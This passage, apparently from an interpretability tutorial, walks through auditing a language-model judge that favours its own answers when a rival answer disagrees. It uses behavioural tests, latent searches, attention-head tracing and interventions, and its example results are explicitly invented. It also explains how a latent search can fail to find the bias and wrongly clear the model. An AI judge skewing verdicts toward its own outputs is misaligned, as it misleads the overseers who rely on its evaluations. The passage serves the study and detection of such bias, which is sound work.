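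J favors its own answer specifically when the rival answer reaches a different conclusion. If J had an innocent reason to prefer A to D, such as judging D's conclusion to be wrong, it should also clearly prefer C to D, since C has the same conclusion as A. But J barely prefers C to D.

The scale of the margins could cause a false alarm. If J's log-odds grew faster than the difference between its scores, two small margins could add up to a large one even in a separable judge. The auditor therefore repeats the test on sets of three answers from other models, two of which agree, choosing sets with similarly small margins. If the predicted and observed margins differ by only 0.05 in these sets, the scale is unlikely to explain the earlier gap of 1.1.

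A check for circular preferences alone would not have found this, because J consistently ranks A first, C second and D third. A cycle would be stronger evidence, though, since no choice of scale could account for it.

The auditor can now go back to the original 1,000 pairs. J chooses its own answer 52 percent of the time in the 600 pairs where the two answers agree, and 77 percent of the time in the 400 where they disagree. The reviewers preferred J's answer in half of the pairs in each group.

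### Searching J's latents

The auditor learns from the behavioral tests what to search for. It may be a property of a single answer, such as J's typical phrasing, or a relation between answers, such as "the answers disagree" or "J's answer is contradicted".

Suppose the auditor finds a latent that distinguishes J's answers from other models' with an AUROC of 0.80. This latent could help J recognize its own writing, but it can't explain the bias by itself. When A comes first, J hasn't read the rival yet, so the latent's activation at A is exactly the same whether the rival is C or D. But J's margin rises from 0.2 with C to 1.4 with D.

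The auditor also searches the second answer and everything after it, where the relation could appear. The best latent for "J's answer is contradicted" scores 0.57 on new questions, which is close to chance.

The search shows only that no single latent in this dictionary reliably tracks J's bias at the positions searched. The relation could still be in an attention score or another place that such a search misses. An auditor who had started with this search might have cleared J, because the dictionary has a latent for J's phrasing but none that tracks the bias, and J's separate scores hardly favor its own answers.

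The auditor's behavioral tests found that J chooses its own answer in 77 percent of disagreements, and that result holds whether or not the search finds the cause. Without those tests, the auditor would have had little reason to search for "J's answer is contradicted."

A search that finds no bias would be stronger evidence with a reward model. If the model's score is a weighted sum of latents plus a small error term, the auditor can add up every contribution to the gap between J's answers and the others. The answers don't attend to each other, so the sum can't miss any attention between them. Many small contributions could still add up to a bias, so the auditor should check the total as well as the largest terms.

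If the search had found a latent for "J's answer is contradicted" that worked on new questions, the auditor would still need to change its strength to find out whether it affects the verdict.

### Tracing attention between the answers

The auditor next looks for heads that attend from one answer to the other. Direct attribution can miss early heads, so a better method is to switch heads off one at a time and see which ones change m(A, D) but barely change m(A, C) and m(C, D).

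Suppose this singles out one head. When A comes first, the head attends from the conclusion of the second answer back to the conclusion of A. Its attention weight is 0.09 if the second answer is C, which agrees with A, and 0.67 if the second answer is D, which doesn't. The attention score is 3.0 higher for D. Splitting the scores into QK attributions shows that pairs of latents for conflicting conclusions account for 2.2 of the difference, and terms involving SAE errors account for the other 0.8.

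The head copies information about J's phrasing from A to D's conclusion. A later MLP can then combine it with the information already there and make J less likely to choose D. When J compares C and D, the head attends just as strongly, because C and D also conflict, but C doesn't have J's phrasing to copy. This would explain why the bias depends on both disagreement and authorship.

It would also explain why the latent search was misleading. After the head acts, the latent for J's phrasing may be active at D's conclusion, even though J didn't write D. Someone who looked only at that activation could conclude that D resembles J's style. The disagreement may have affected only where the head attended.

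So far this is only a hypothesis, and the unexplained 0.8 could have another cause. The auditor must also trace the reverse order, where D comes first and the head has to copy information from D to A's position. J may produce the same bias in a different way in that order, and an account of one order would explain only half of its verdicts.

### Changing the comparison

The last step is to change the suspected comparison and see whether the verdict changes as predicted. At D's conclusion, the auditor replaces the latents for D's conclusion with those for C's, but only in the input to this head's query, so the rest of J still processes D normally. If the account is right, m(A, D) should fall from 1.4 toward 0.3, and m(C, D) should stay near 0.1. The same change in other heads, and a random change of equal size in this head, should have much less effect. For pairs in the reverse order, the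 auditor makes the corresponding change at A's conclusion.

As the self-preference vectors showed, the auditor has to check both that J's bias has shrunk and that J still chooses its own answer when that answer is better. The table uses the 400 disagreements from the original pairs, with one order-independent verdict for each. The last row shows a steering vector that mostly pushes J toward the other answer.

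| Intervention (invented results) | Justified self-choices, of 200 | Unjustified self-choices, of 200 | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 128 | 63% |
| Change to the head's query | 172 | 50 | 80.5% |
| Steering vector | 20 | 4 | 54% |

The steering vector removes 97 percent of the unjustified self-choices, but it also removes 89 percent of the justified ones, so J agrees with the reviewers less than before. The change to the query removes 61 percent of the unjustified self-choices and only 4 percent of the justified ones.

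This result would be good evidence that the head's comparison of conclusions causes much of J's bias, because J's total self-choices fall from 308 to 222, which removes about 80 percent of the excess over the reviewers' 200. Other heads may cause the remaining excess. The effect could also differ for new topics or rivals, so the auditor should repeat the test on questions that weren't used to find the head.

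If changing the head had done nothing, the hypothesis could still be partly right, because later heads may compensate, as Kamath and colleagues suspected in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Freezing the other heads' attention, as they did, would help show whether the hypothesis was wrong or later heads were compensating.

J could also have passed the behavioral tests. If it had chosen its own answer in exactly half of the 400 disagreements, the 95 percent interval would run from about 45 to 55 percent. That interval would rule out a bias as large as the 27 points in the example, but not one of 3 points. Ruling out a bias of more than 1 point would take nearly 10,000 disagreements, and the result would apply only to similar questions and rivals.
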